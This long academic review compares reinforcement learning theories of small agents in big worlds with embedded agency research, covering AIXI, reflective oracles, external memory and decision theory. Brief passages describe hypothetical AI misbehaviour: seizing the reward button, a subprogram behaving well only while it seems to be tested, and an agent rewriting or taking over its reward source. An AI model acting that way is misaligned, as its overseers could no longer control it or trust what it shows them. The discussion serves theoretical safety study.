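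Linear agents with fewer weights also observe less of their environment, so the experiment can't separate the effects of limited memory from those of limited observation. The deep Q-networks avoid this problem, but their measured capacity excludes a replay buffer of up to a million past experiences.

The definition of an artifact doesn't fit the experiments well either. It is too strict for the fading trail, which shows that an earlier visit is very likely but not certain. Martin and colleagues agree that external memory doesn't always have to provide certainty, and they leave artifacts with only partial information to future work. The definition is also too loose, because even the empty grid contains artifacts under it. The agent always starts in the same cell, so the view from any other cell guarantees that the agent saw the starting view earlier. Martin has since tightened the definition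 by adding a condition on what the agent observes in between.

The slime mould is better evidence of external memory because each organism made its own trail, and the researchers checked that the coating did not otherwise affect its ability to find sugar.

Martin and colleagues also argue that their artifacts meet three conditions for memory that other researchers have drawn from the philosopher Kourken Michaelian's work. A memory must help with decisions and be able to change, and some process must select what is relevant. The painted paths never change, so they fail the second condition, and Martin and colleagues suggest that the conditions may need refining. Michaelian (2012), in *Is external memory memory?*, concludes that external memory is not memory, because people design notebooks to preserve information, whereas the brain reconstructs what it recalls and has to forget a great deal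 to work well. He adds that a notebook could still be part of somebody's mind. For the theory of small agents, whether an artifact counts as memory matters less than whether it lets the agent manage with less capacity.

### Leaving marks on purpose

In the trail experiment, marks appear wherever the agent goes. The agent has no action for leaving a mark and doesn't plan to use the marks later. Martin and colleagues present this as a strength because it shows that an agent can benefit from external memory without trying to. They list as an open question whether agents can learn to create useful marks deliberately.

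Earlier work partly answers this question, although Martin and colleagues say there was no empirical evidence before their own that agents can externalise memory. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues, 2019), an agent watched two flashes on a screen, between 0.17 and 1.67 seconds apart, then had to wait for the same length of time before looking at a target. A version whose network had internal memory learned to do this almost perfectly. It kept its gaze nearly still between the flashes, then moved it steadily to reach the target at the right time. Another version had no internal memory but still learned the task fairly well. After the first flash, it moved its gaze along a fixed route, so the point it had reached by the second flash showed how much time had passed. It then followed another route to the target.

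This is stronger evidence than a painted path because the position of the gaze depends on the agent's own past actions, and the agent learned the movements because they brought reward. This agent was less accurate than the one with internal memory, especially on intervals it hadn't practised.

A designer can also give the agent explicit tools for storing information. In *Learning Policies with External Memory* (Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, 1999), the agent can set a few memory bits and sees them along with each new observation. With enough bits, the agent can behave optimally without internal memory, even though it sees only part of its environment.

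Learning to use such tools is harder. In *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) point out that an agent gets no reward at the moment it writes a note, and that standard methods tend to treat the note's later benefits as noise. An agent may discover the habit by luck, but they doubt that it can do so reliably from reward alone. They propose, so far only in outline, an additional drive towards a good fit between agent and environment. The gaze experiment shows that reward can be enough when the delay is short, so their argument applies best to notes that become useful much later.

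### Where the agent ends

Martin and colleagues conclude that memory can extend across the usual agent boundary. But their test depends on a fixed boundary, because they have to decide which weights to count. If they counted the trail as part of the agent, the agent would have more capacity and none of its memory would be external. Their results still show that capacity measured inside the boundary is a poor guide to what an agent can achieve. A designer may be able to improve a small agent by marking its surroundings instead of enlarging its network.

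Theorists have some freedom in placing the boundary between agent and environment. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the textbook by Sutton and Andrew Barto, puts it at the limit of what the agent controls absolutely. By this rule, even the direction of the agent's gaze is part of the environment, since the agent can only shift it a little at each step. The chapter also allows different boundaries for different purposes. In the history-based formalism, agent and environment are symmetric. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) points out that swapping the actions and observations turns every agent into an environment and vice versa.

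The choice of boundary still affects what theorists can prove. Jiang gives an example in which the assumptions behind a guarantee hold under one boundary and fail under another, although the learning algorithm can't distinguish the two cases. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a frame of reference.

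According to Harutyunyan and colleagues, the philosophers Adams and Aizawa object to the extended mind by arguing that relying on a notebook doesn't make it part of the person who uses it. The path experiments don't settle this question, but a designer who only wants to know how large a network to build doesn't need an answer.

The designer needs to know how reliable the external memory is. Clark and Chalmers require that it be generally available when the agent needs it, which is true of Otto's notebook but not of a trail on the far side of the grid. A bigger world has room for more marks, but the agent has to find them again, and other agents may erase or forge them. Internal memory is usually safer, but if the agent is itself a region of its environment, a stray glider can damage its memory as easily as it can damage a trail.

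## Agents that must model a world containing themselves

An agent that leaves notes in its surroundings still has to predict how those surroundings will change, and they include the agent itself. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems this creates.

"Embedded Agency" contrasts two characters, the first of whom, Alexei, is playing a video game. He observes the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He is smart enough to model the whole game, along with every other game it might turn out to be. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can change him.

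An agent that is part of its environment differs in four ways from one that acts on its environment from outside. First, it has no clean input and output channels, because the environment may contain copies of the agent or people who can predict it, and its decision can then matter in several places at once. Second, it is smaller than the environment, so it can't hold a full model of the environment, which would have to include a full model of the agent itself. Third, it can reason about itself and alter itself. Fourth, it is made of the same kind of parts as everything around it, so its parts can break or work against each other.

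### Four families of problems

Demski and Garrabrant sort the open problems into four overlapping families. In *decision theory*, the problem is how an agent can compare its options when its choice is itself a fact about the world. Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program, which searches for proofs about what each choice leads to. If it proves that taking the $5 pays more, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

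If there were a proof of the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing", the agent would find it and take the $5. The statement would then be true, because the agent did not take the $10 and logicians count any "if" sentence with a false condition as true. The agent's logic can prove that a proof of the statement would make it true. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement. An agent that searches for long enough therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

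Demski and Garrabrant don't expect real machines to make this mistake. They take it as a sign that theorists lack a good account of what "would happen" if an agent did something it won't do. An agent that sometimes acts at random can learn from the results, but the results can mislead it when others respond to its usual behaviour. For example, a security guard might get away with one unpredictable theft, but an employer who is a good judge of character would never hire a habitual thief.

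The problem of *embedded world-models* is how to fit a useful model of the world into a small part of it. If the builders of an unfinished road will look at any map of its route and then go another way, no map can be right, because each one changes the road. Even when nobody reacts to the model, the agent may be too small to work out what the model implies. An agent in the Game of Life could know the rule and the starting pattern exactly and still not know what the grid will look like after a million steps. Demski and Garrabrant call this *logical uncertainty*. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for it, because it assigns a probability of 1 to every logical consequence of what an agent knows.

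*Robust delegation* is the problem of building, or becoming, a more capable successor that still pursues the original goal. For example, programmers might reward a machine by pressing a button whenever it does something they like. A capable enough machine would get more reward by seizing the button than by doing what they like.

*Subsystem alignment* is the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against the whole. It is hardest when the agent finds its parts by trial and error. Suppose an agent needs a program that never outputs 0, and it can test programs but can't understand them. A program that has output a million 1s may still output a 0 next. If the program pursues a goal of its own, it might behave well only while it seems to be under test.

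### AIXI and realizability

Hutter's AIXI, which dates from 2000, is a mathematical model of an agent that is separate from its environment. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far, given the actions it took. A program of n bits gets a weight of 2^(−n), so simpler explanations count for more. AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that its later actions will also be the best available.

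Suppose only two programs fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 13. The shorter program has 8 times the weight of the longer one, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 8/9 and 1/9. If the left button gives a reward of 1 under the shorter program and 0 under the longer one, its expected reward is 0.89. If the right button gives 0 under the shorter program and 10 under the longer one, its expected reward is 1.11, so AIXI presses the right button.

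The main guarantees for agents like AIXI depend on *realizability*, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent can consider. This assumption fails if, for example, an agent believes that a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, with both equally likely, but the coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Once heads are ten ahead, the agent is 98% sure of 60%. Since a fair coin will eventually put tails ten ahead too, the agent will later be just as sure of 40%, and it will keep switching between the two forever.

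The agent's forecasts degrade less than its beliefs. Its total logarithmic loss never exceeds that of the better of its two hypotheses by more than 1 bit. AIXI's predictions have a similar guarantee relative to every computable predictor, whether or not the world is computable. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that all known guarantees about how well AIXI acts assume realizability.

An environment that contains AIXI is not among AIXI's hypotheses, because those are all computable and AIXI is not. Any agent that can learn to predict every computable sequence must itself be uncomputable. If a program could do this, you could write a second program that runs it and always outputs the symbol it considers less likely. The second program's output would be computable, yet the first program would never learn to predict it. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain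 of Truth Problem*, observe that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

AIXI assumes unlimited computation and a world simpler than itself. Demski and Garrabrant object that it explains rationality by making the agent much bigger than its world, which rules out the situation they want to understand, where the agent is part of the world it must model. They don't object to studying a model that nobody can run.

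### Letting the world compute the agent

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes the separation between agent and world in two steps. The first lets the environment read and rewrite the agent's program and memory, while an outside machine with unlimited computing power still runs the program. No agent can then do as well as every other agent in every environment, because for any agent there is an environment that detects its program, always gives it a reward of 0, and gives every other agent 1.

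They then remove the outside machine, so that the environment computes the agent as well. Let π(t) be the contents of the agent's part of the world at time t. The value of a sequence of such contents is

V(π(1), …, π(t−1)) = Σ ρ(π(t) | π(1), …, π(t−1)) × [γ(t) · u(π(1), …, π(t)) + V(π(1), …, π(t))]

The sum runs over all possible values of π(t). The function ρ gives the designer's beliefs about how the world changes, u measures how good the result is, and γ(t) sets the weight of each moment. The best agent is the starting program π(1) of at most l bits that has the highest value.

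In Orseau and Ring's example, the world is the Game of Life and the agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern they call its heart. The utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Gliders from outside can destroy the heart, so a good starting pattern may have to detect and avoid them. The agent may also move away from its original square or merge with its surroundings, and Orseau and Ring accept that its boundary can blur or disappear after the first step.

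The only limit on the agent is l, the length of its starting program. After that, it has whatever time and memory the world provides. The designer needs far more time and memory, because the equation requires the expected future of every possible starting pattern, and even a square of 10 × 10 cells has about 10³⁰ of them.

Orseau and Ring say that their approach avoids the problem of self-reference, since the best program will reason about itself exactly as much as is useful. The best program does this by definition, but the definition doesn't indicate how it would reason. Demski and Garrabrant object that the theory relies on a superintelligent designer who looks at the world from outside. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) think the theory captures all the problems of embeddedness but assumes too little to be a useful theory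 of intelligence.

Self-reference also comes up when someone tries to write the agent's program. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) presents work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on agents that treat their future selves as part of the environment. In one model based on formal logic, a naive agent of this kind can put off an important task forever, because each day it proves that a later version of itself will do the task.

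### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

Other agents make realizability harder. In game theory, a player's beliefs contain a *grain of truth* if the player gives some probability to what the other players will actually do. Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, and each believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown step, or until somebody defects, and then defect forever. The best response to this belief is always a strategy of the same kind, so both players can be right. Leike and colleagues note that this may no longer hold if the players also consider tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. The best response may then be a strategy that neither player considered, and adding it changes the beliefs and therefore the best response.

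In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if the choices match. If each player is a program that predicts the other by running it, neither program finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) gives both players access to an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", where the program may itself consult the device. The device, called a *reflective oracle*, answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

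This last provision prevents paradoxes. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself outputs 1 more than half the time, and outputs 1 only if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never output 1, so the answer would be wrong. If the oracle always answered no, the program would always output 1, and the answer would again be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

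An agent can use such an oracle to choose between two options with utilities between 0 and 1. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

½ + ½ × (expected utility of option 1 − expected utility of option 0)

and asks the oracle whether this exceeds ½. In matching pennies, suppose the oracle's answers made the first player choose heads 60% of the time. The second player would do better with tails, so the oracle would have to make it choose tails every time. The first player would then do better with tails, which contradicts the 60%. Only an even split for both players is consistent, and this is the game's Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, although nobody has told them which parts of their world are players.

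Leike and colleagues show that a program can approximate a reflective oracle more and more closely, though no program can act as one. Their procedure lists all possible questions and finds rough answers to the first few, chosen to be consistent with short runs of the programs involved. It then takes in more questions while refining its answers. Every answer eventually settles, but there is no way to tell when it has. Using a reflective oracle, they construct a set of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the set.

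Even so, a grain of truth doesn't guarantee good behaviour. If one wrong move could do permanent damage, a Bayesian agent may avoid a harmless action forever because it mistakenly thinks the action is dangerous. Leike and colleagues avoid this problem with Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random, acts on it for a while, then draws another. If all agents do this, they approach a Nash equilibrium even in an unknown game. Like deviation regret, this result measures an agent only against what it can still achieve, so an agent that does itself permanent damage while exploring isn't penalised for it.

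Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, complete and extend these proofs. They also discuss the essential but hard-to-justify assumption that all players consult the same oracle. The many reflective oracles can favour different equilibria. If two drivers meet on a narrow road, one oracle may have both keep left and another may have both keep right, so drivers who consulted different oracles could crash. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption more sensible for an agent that is only predicting itself, and perhaps for members of a common culture.

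Even an agent with no model of its world may have to predict itself. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes one that predicts only its own future reward. Because that reward depends on the agent's later choices, the agent too needs a grain of truth about itself, which Kim and Lee also supply with a reflective oracle.

Agents with a reflective oracle are no more powerful than the worlds they consider, which removes AIXI's main defect. Wyeth and Hutter call this version of AIXI excellent and perhaps underappreciated. But they consider it seriously limited because it still assumes unlimited computation, which makes it unclear what the theory implies about a self-improving agent.

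### Treating actions as evidence

AIXI treats its own actions as outside inputs that its hypotheses don't have to explain. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant, *joint AIXI*, whose hypotheses each predict the whole sequence of actions and observations, so the agent's own actions become evidence about the world. Suppose joint AIXI has two equally likely hypotheses, and it goes left with a probability of 90% under the first and 10% under the second. When it evaluates going left, it assigns the first hypothesis a probability of 90% and the second 10%. Ordinary AIXI would leave both at 50%.

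Researchers had usually assumed without proof that this design fails. Like AIXI, it calculates its actions by a method more powerful than any of its hypotheses, so no hypothesis describes how it will act. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

In that case, joint AIXI's predictor can fail to learn a trivial environment where the action is 0 or 1 and the reward always equals the action. For some sequences of actions, the probability it gives the correct reward keeps falling below some fixed level under 100%. If that level is 90%, then after fifty such drops the predictor has given the actual sequence of rewards a probability of at most about 0.5%, and this keeps shrinking towards zero. Ordinary AIXI avoids this problem because one of its hypotheses is that the reward equals the action, which predicts every reward correctly whatever the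 actions are.

The predictor always reserves some probability for nothing more happening, because some programs stop producing output. *Normalisation* changes the predictor by removing this reserve and scaling up the other probabilities. If the predictor gives 60% to a reward of 1, 20% to a reward of 0 and 20% to nothing, the normalised forecasts are 75% and 25%. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised predictor eventually learns any computable environment that involves no chance and never stops, even if an adversary chooses the actions. It follows that the original predictor's lapses in the copying environment come from the probability it gives to nothing more happening, not from predicting the wrong reward.

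Neither result shows how joint AIXI would behave. No computable rule generates the troublesome actions, but joint AIXI isn't computable, so it might choose them. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to environments that involve chance, but they haven't proved that it doesn't.

### When other agents are similar

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops joint prediction into a theory of several agents learning about one another. Each agent has hypotheses about *universes* that include both the agent and its environment. It learns about itself from its past actions and about the rest of the universe from its observations. It evaluates an action by predicting what will happen given that it takes that action.

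An agent's model of itself matters most when other agents resemble it. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 5 while the other player gets 0. In classical game theory, defecting is better whatever the other player does. But suppose an agent assigns probability q to the other player making the same choice it does. It then expects 3q from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from defecting, so it should cooperate if q is above 5/7, or about 71%, as it would be for an agent that knows it is playing an exact copy of itself (q = 1).

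Philosophers call this way of choosing *evidential decision theory*. Under the more orthodox *causal decision theory*, an agent considers only what its action causes, and one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the evidential approach is rational for embedded agents because similarities between agents are real facts about the world. For example, several AI systems may run the same underlying model.

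An agent that prefers simple universes provably always expects some similarity between itself and another agent, because a universe that uses one program twice has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs. The effect may be tiny at first. Suppose each agent's program takes 1,000 bits and specifying that it is used again takes 20 bits. A universe with two copies then gets 2^980 times the weight of a universe with two unrelated programs, but there are 2^1000 times as many universes with unrelated programs. Unrelated programs are therefore still favoured by about a million to one. If the two agents then make the same choice in twenty yes-or-no decisions, the odds become roughly even. The agent now expects the next choice to match with a probability of 75%, which is just enough to make it cooperate.

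The beliefs that support cooperation can persist even when they are false. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs. Suppose an agent believes the other player is a copy of itself, but the other player always cooperates regardless. Both cooperate forever, and the agent never observes anything that contradicts its belief. It could have earned 5 per round instead of 3 by defecting. Agents approach an equilibrium based on their true similarities only under additional conditions.

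An agent that treats its actions as evidence must also work out what to expect from an action it never takes, as in the $5 and $10 problem. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a machine that always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly, because it would go right only if it were malfunctioning. If that is its only reason for going left, it has reasoned badly, and an agent that treats its actions as evidence could make the same mistake.

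All these results require a grain of truth, which is harder to guarantee when each agent's predictions include its own behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a suitable predictor exists, the Reflective Universal Inductor. It can reason consistently about universes whose agents use the same predictor, and they offer it as an alternative to reflective oracles. Its hypotheses include every computable universe, so exact predictions would take unlimited computation. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that the theory may still help to explain current AI systems built on large pretrained models, which also predict actions and observations together.

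## Where the models meet embedded agency and where they part

Meulemans and colleagues place the agent inside its universe but give it unlimited computation. Most of the reinforcement learning models limit the agent but leave it outside its environment. Both kinds of theory reject the assumption that an agent can represent every possible world. In 2025, some reinforcement learning researchers began to describe their own agents as embedded. How much the two lines of research agree depends partly on what each means by a small agent.

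### Which agent is bigger?

Suppose two agents watch the same fair coin. The first, the recorder, stores the last eight tosses, one bit each, and combines them using eight hard-wired weights. The second, the shuffler, stores only the latest toss and has one weight for it. It also stores 20 random bits, which it redraws at every step and uses to break ties.

| Measure of size | Used by | Recorder | Shuffler |
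|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agent states | Abel and colleagues, on convergence | 256 | 2,097,152 |
| Entropy of the agent state | Kumar and colleagues | 8 bits | 21 bits |
| Information kept about the history | Wen and colleagues | 8 bits | 1 bit |
| Cells of internal state | Lewandowski and colleagues | 8 | 21 |
| Number of weights | Martin and colleagues | 8 | 1 |

The shuffler is larger by three measures and the recorder by two. A limit of 10 bits on entropy would allow the recorder but not the shuffler, while a limit of 5 bits on information about the history would do the opposite. Two theorems about "the best agent of a given size" may therefore be about different agents. An agent's entropy also depends on its design. If the shuffler used its pad to count steps, it would still have 2,097,152 states, but its entropy would fall to 1 bit, because the count at any given step is certain.

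Lewandowski and colleagues mix two of these measures. They write that an agent's capacity is at most the size of its internal state space, but their symbol for this size counts cells, not states. They also say that no agent's behaviour can continue for more than this number of steps without repeating. That is true of the number of states, at least while the input stays the same, but not of the number of cells. An agent with 21 cells can count through 2,097,152 steps before it repeats.

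Researchers on embedded agency have been less interested in measuring size. Orseau and Ring limit the length of the agent's starting program but set no limit after that. Demski and Garrabrant don't quantify size, and the logical uncertainty that concerns them comes from a shortage of computing time, which none of the five measures captures.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, add a measure that connects the agent's size to the world's. They ask how much someone would learn about an environment from being told its best policy. The environment has n states and m actions, the agent sees the state, and at the outset every set of transition probabilities is equally likely. There are mⁿ policies that pick one fixed action in each state. Swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy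 is best into an environment where another is, so each policy is best in an equal share of environments. Learning which policy is best therefore narrows the possibilities by a factor of mⁿ, which amounts to

n × log₂ m bits

In an environment with 1,000 states and 4 actions, the best policy can be stored in 2,000 bits. A complete description of the environment would need about four million transition probabilities, so the policy contains only a small part of that information.

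By this measure, the recorder and the shuffler both have size zero if they know from the start that the coin is fair. The recorder's eight bits describe its history and give no information about the coin.

The formula also gives some support to the big world hypothesis. The required information grows in proportion to the number of states, so an agent with a fixed memory can't store the best policy for most very large environments of this kind. But these environments have no regularities, so the effect of an action in one state is no guide to its effect in another. In a real building, turning left works much the same way in every corridor. The best policy for a regular environment can be far shorter, just as the short method for addition that children learn at school works for numbers of any length.

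### The models side by side

In the table below, the designer is whoever chooses the agent. The last column shows whether the model deals with goals that must survive when the agent changes itself, or with parts of the agent that work against one another.

| Model | Drops realizability? | Agent inside the world? | Agent models itself? | World can alter the agent except through observations? | Lasting goals, conflicting parts |
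|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | Left out |
| Kumar and colleagues | For the agent only | No | No | No | Left out |
| Abel and colleagues, on continual learning | For the agent only | No | No | No | Left out |
| Lewandowski and colleagues | Yes | Yes | It predicts its own outputs | No, since everything that reaches it counts as an observation | Two parts have partly opposed aims |
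| Martin and colleagues | Yes | Only its external memory | No | Only its external memory | Left out |
| AIXI | No | No | No | No | Left out |
| Orseau and Ring | For the agent only | Yes | As far as is useful | Yes | The designer's utility function decides |
| Agents with reflective oracles | No, but they can satisfy it | As one program among others | Yes | No | Left out |

The reinforcement learning models go further on realizability than most theories of embedded agency do. Demski and Garrabrant treat the failure of realizability as a central problem, but agents with a reflective oracle still need the assumption, and the oracle only makes it possible to satisfy. Dong and colleagues prove a guarantee without assuming realizability.

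They can do this because their agent has no hypotheses that could be false. It stores the values of actions, and the theorem concerns only the reward it earns. Demski and Garrabrant also want a theory of belief. They list what can go wrong when all of an agent's hypotheses are false. Its probabilities may not match how often events happen, its estimates of averages may be arbitrarily bad, and it may be wrong about hidden quantities and about what causes what. An agent without beliefs avoids these errors, but it doesn't show what a small agent should believe about a big world.

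Other models assume realizability for the designer but not for the agent. Kumar and colleagues measure an agent's error against the best forecast from the whole history, which only someone with the right starting probabilities could compute. Orseau and Ring evaluate agents using the designer's beliefs about the world. Abel and colleagues describe an "agent designer" who picks the best of the available agents for a given environment. Demski and Garrabrant's objection to Orseau and Ring's outside designer therefore applies to much of the big world work too.

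The models also differ in which limits they include. Logical uncertainty falls under what Kumar and colleagues call inferential error, but their theory of forgetting and implasticity covers only informational error, so it assumes unlimited deduction. Demski and Garrabrant describe a theory that emphasizes limits on deduction instead, the "logical induction" that Garrabrant and others proposed in 2016. An ideal Bayesian never accepts a set of bets that is certain to lose money. An agent that hasn't worked out all the consequences of its beliefs can't guarantee this, so the theory considers only bets that depend on consequences the agent could compute quickly. A full account of small agents would have to include limits on both memory and deduction.

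### The case for strong convergence

Both sides share the premise that the world is bigger than the agent, and they state it in almost the same words. Demski and Garrabrant write of "the fact that the world is bigger than you", and Lewandowski and colleagues took their title from the same idea. Both sides support the premise by pointing to other agents. Demski and Garrabrant observe that game theorists can't make every player larger than its world, because the world contains the other players. Sutton told his interviewers at Sequoia Capital that he cared what was going on in their minds, because he had talked to them about investing that day, and that he couldn't learn this from any artificial data.

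Demski and Garrabrant point out that an embedded agent can't expect the future to resemble its training data. To rule out surprises, it would need an exact model of everything relevant in its future and would have to run that model repeatedly during training. Behdin and colleagues give much the same reason for letting an agent keep learning after release.

Some reinforcement learning researchers now connect the big world hypothesis to embedded agency. Lewandowski and colleagues argue that the physical world is bigger than any agent in it, so embedded agency could be "a natural formalization" of the hypothesis. This explains why an agent must be smaller than its environment however good its hardware is, which the hypothesis had not explained before. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues list embedded agency, the agent boundary and the extended mind among the subjects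 that the field's basic mathematical language mostly can't express. They want a standard model of an agent that would help researchers study these subjects.

On this view, researchers using the big world models are already solving one of the four families of problems, embedded world-models. An agent that can't represent its world needs a simplification that is good enough to act on, and Dong and colleagues bound how much performance the agent can lose if the simplification is bad. Wen and colleagues work out which facts an agent with a small memory should keep.

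### The case for weak convergence

Demski and Garrabrant anticipated this argument. They write that an embedded agent needs more than approximate solutions to the problem AIXI solves, because it also faces problems of a different kind. Most of the big world models omit those problems, and the model that puts its agent inside the world soon reintroduces the clean interface between agent and environment.

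Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an embedded automaton is equivalent to an ordinary agent. In their proof, the environment state is the whole grid, including the agent's own cells. Those cells and the input determine the output, so the environment state already fixes the agent's action. To find out what another action would have led to, a theorist has to overwrite the output cells and let the grid run from there. The $5 and $10 problem arises in the same way.

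Often the overwriting is harmless, but suppose the grid contains two identical regions that receive identical inputs and play the prisoner's dilemma with the same rewards as before. Both follow the same rule, so they always make the same choice. If the theorist overwrites one region's output, defecting looks better, because it raises that region's reward from 3 to 5 or from 0 to 1. If the theorist instead changes the rule that both regions follow, cooperating looks better, because it earns 3 instead of 1. The equivalence proof assumes the first method without justification. Demski and Garrabrant say that in such cases an agent might think it controls both copies or only itself, depending on where it draws its boundary.

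An environment much larger than the agent is more likely to contain copies of it. Demski and Garrabrant give this as an example of how their four complications are entangled, since copies destroy the clean interface between agent and environment. The big world papers start from the same difference in size but conclude only that the agent should keep adapting. Yet Sutton himself told Sequoia Capital that robots will be digital and easy to copy, so people will copy an existing robot and let it go on learning instead of training each one from scratch. The copies would come to behave differently as they learned different things, but at first they would respond to the same situation in the same way.

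Self-reference does appear in one big world model, although Lewandowski and colleagues don't present it that way. In their experiment, the policy gets more reward when a frozen copy of the agent's predictor is wrong about what the agent will do next, much like the road builders who look at a map of their route and then go another way. This causes no paradox, because the policy also gets more reward when the version of the predictor that keeps learning is right. The agent therefore has to act in ways that its predictor gets wrong at first and then learns to predict. It even plans ahead by simulating how its predictor will learn. These opposed aims are part of the design, whereas Demski and Garrabrant worry about conflicts that nobody intended.

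The models differ most from embedded agency on goals. Abel and colleagues leave open whether the reward comes from a function inside the agent or arrives as part of each observation. They say the choice doesn't affect their framing, but it would matter a great deal for an embedded agent. An agent that can rewrite itself might change its own reward function, and one that can act on its surroundings might take control of an outside source of reward.

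An agent that does not tamper with its reward could still lose track of its goal. Demski and Garrabrant note that people seem to value only things that exist in high-level descriptions of the world, and that a more accurate model may contain no such things. Someone who wants to protect a forest would need a way to translate that goal into a physics that describes only particles. Demski and Garrabrant call this an *ontological crisis*. An agent that continually replaces its features, as Sutton recommends, might face small crises of this kind all the time. The problem does not arise in the big world models because someone other than the agent turns the goal into a numerical reward.

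The weak reading is therefore closer to the truth at present. Research on the big world models has made real progress on how a small agent can act well without a correct model of its world. It has barely addressed decision theory, delegation or conflict between an agent's parts. This is partly by choice, since a designer who controls the reward and runs a single agent can often ignore all three.

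### How independent are the two lines?

Agreement between two groups is better evidence if they reached it separately than if one learned it from the other. The big world papers are far from independent. Benjamin Van Roy co-wrote the papers by Dong and colleagues, Lu and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues, along with *The Need for a Big World Simulator* and Abel and colleagues' two 2023 papers on continual learning and convergence. Lewandowski, Saurabh Kumar and Hong Jun Jeon also co-wrote the simulator paper. In their 2025 paper, Lewandowski and colleagues thank Kumar and Jeon, as well as David Abel and Anna Harutyunyan, who wrote *Three Dogmas* with Mark Ho.

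The links between the two sides are older and weaker. Mark Ring, whose 1994 thesis began the study of continual reinforcement learning, co-wrote the 2012 paper with Orseau. Abel and colleagues thank Ring in *Three Dogmas* and credit embedded agency to that paper. They don't cite Demski and Garrabrant, whose survey also discusses it.

Both sides also draw on general reinforcement learning, which Hutter and his students developed around AIXI to study agents in the widest possible class of environments. Abel and colleagues credit it, and work by Ring, Dong and Lu, with inspiring their notation. Demski and Garrabrant call AIXI both a foil and an inspiration, because it makes them feel they really understand how an agent outside its world works, and they want to understand embedded agents equally well. Both sides cite the doctoral thesis of Jan Leike, who worked on the grain of truth problem with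 two of the inventors of reflective oracles. Some of their agreement therefore comes from rejecting the same picture of an agent.

Their reasons for rejecting it seem to be separate. In 2007, Sutton and his co-authors were studying learners too simple for their environments. Demski and Garrabrant worked on problems of logic and decision-making at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and their long reference list includes nothing by Sutton or Van Roy. But their agreement means little, because the premise is hard to deny, and Sutton himself calls it obvious. Agreement on a precise theory would mean more, but the one attempt at such a theory, by Lewandowski and colleagues, isn't independent, since it cites both Demski and Garrabrant and the 2012 paper. Lewandowski and colleagues also note that the earlier work on embedding AIXI didn't consider learning under limited capacity.

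Researchers in agent foundations, the field that Demski and Garrabrant belong to, do not appear to have published a direct response to the big world papers. Wyeth and Hutter's April 2025 review of progress on embedded versions of AIXI cites 16 works, none of them from the big world literature. This is partly because they set out to study variants of AIXI, but the two literatures are separate even though Hutter, Abel and all of Abel's co-authors on the definition of continual learning are affiliated with Google DeepMind. The funding also comes from different sources. Wyeth had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, part of the effective altruism movement's EA Funds, while Canadian research programmes supported Lewandowski and colleagues.

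Some work on agent foundations also borrows from reinforcement learning. Harwood and colleagues take up a question from agent foundations, whether an agent that behaves successfully must contain a model of its world. They express it in the standard terms of reinforcement learning (states, actions and rewards), discuss the hypothesis that rewards can represent any goal, and cite Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*. This gives them an exact answer where the field often has only informal arguments. But they also take on the assumptions that Demski and Garrabrant wanted to escape, because their agent stands outside its environment and sees the complete state at every step.

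### What each side wants from a theory

Demski and Garrabrant describe a programmer who complains that a theorist's model would take far too long to run. The theorist answers that the model is meant to explain something that also occurs in programs people do run, not to be run itself. Demski and Garrabrant side with the theorist. A theory of embedded agency could succeed by this standard without producing an algorithm.

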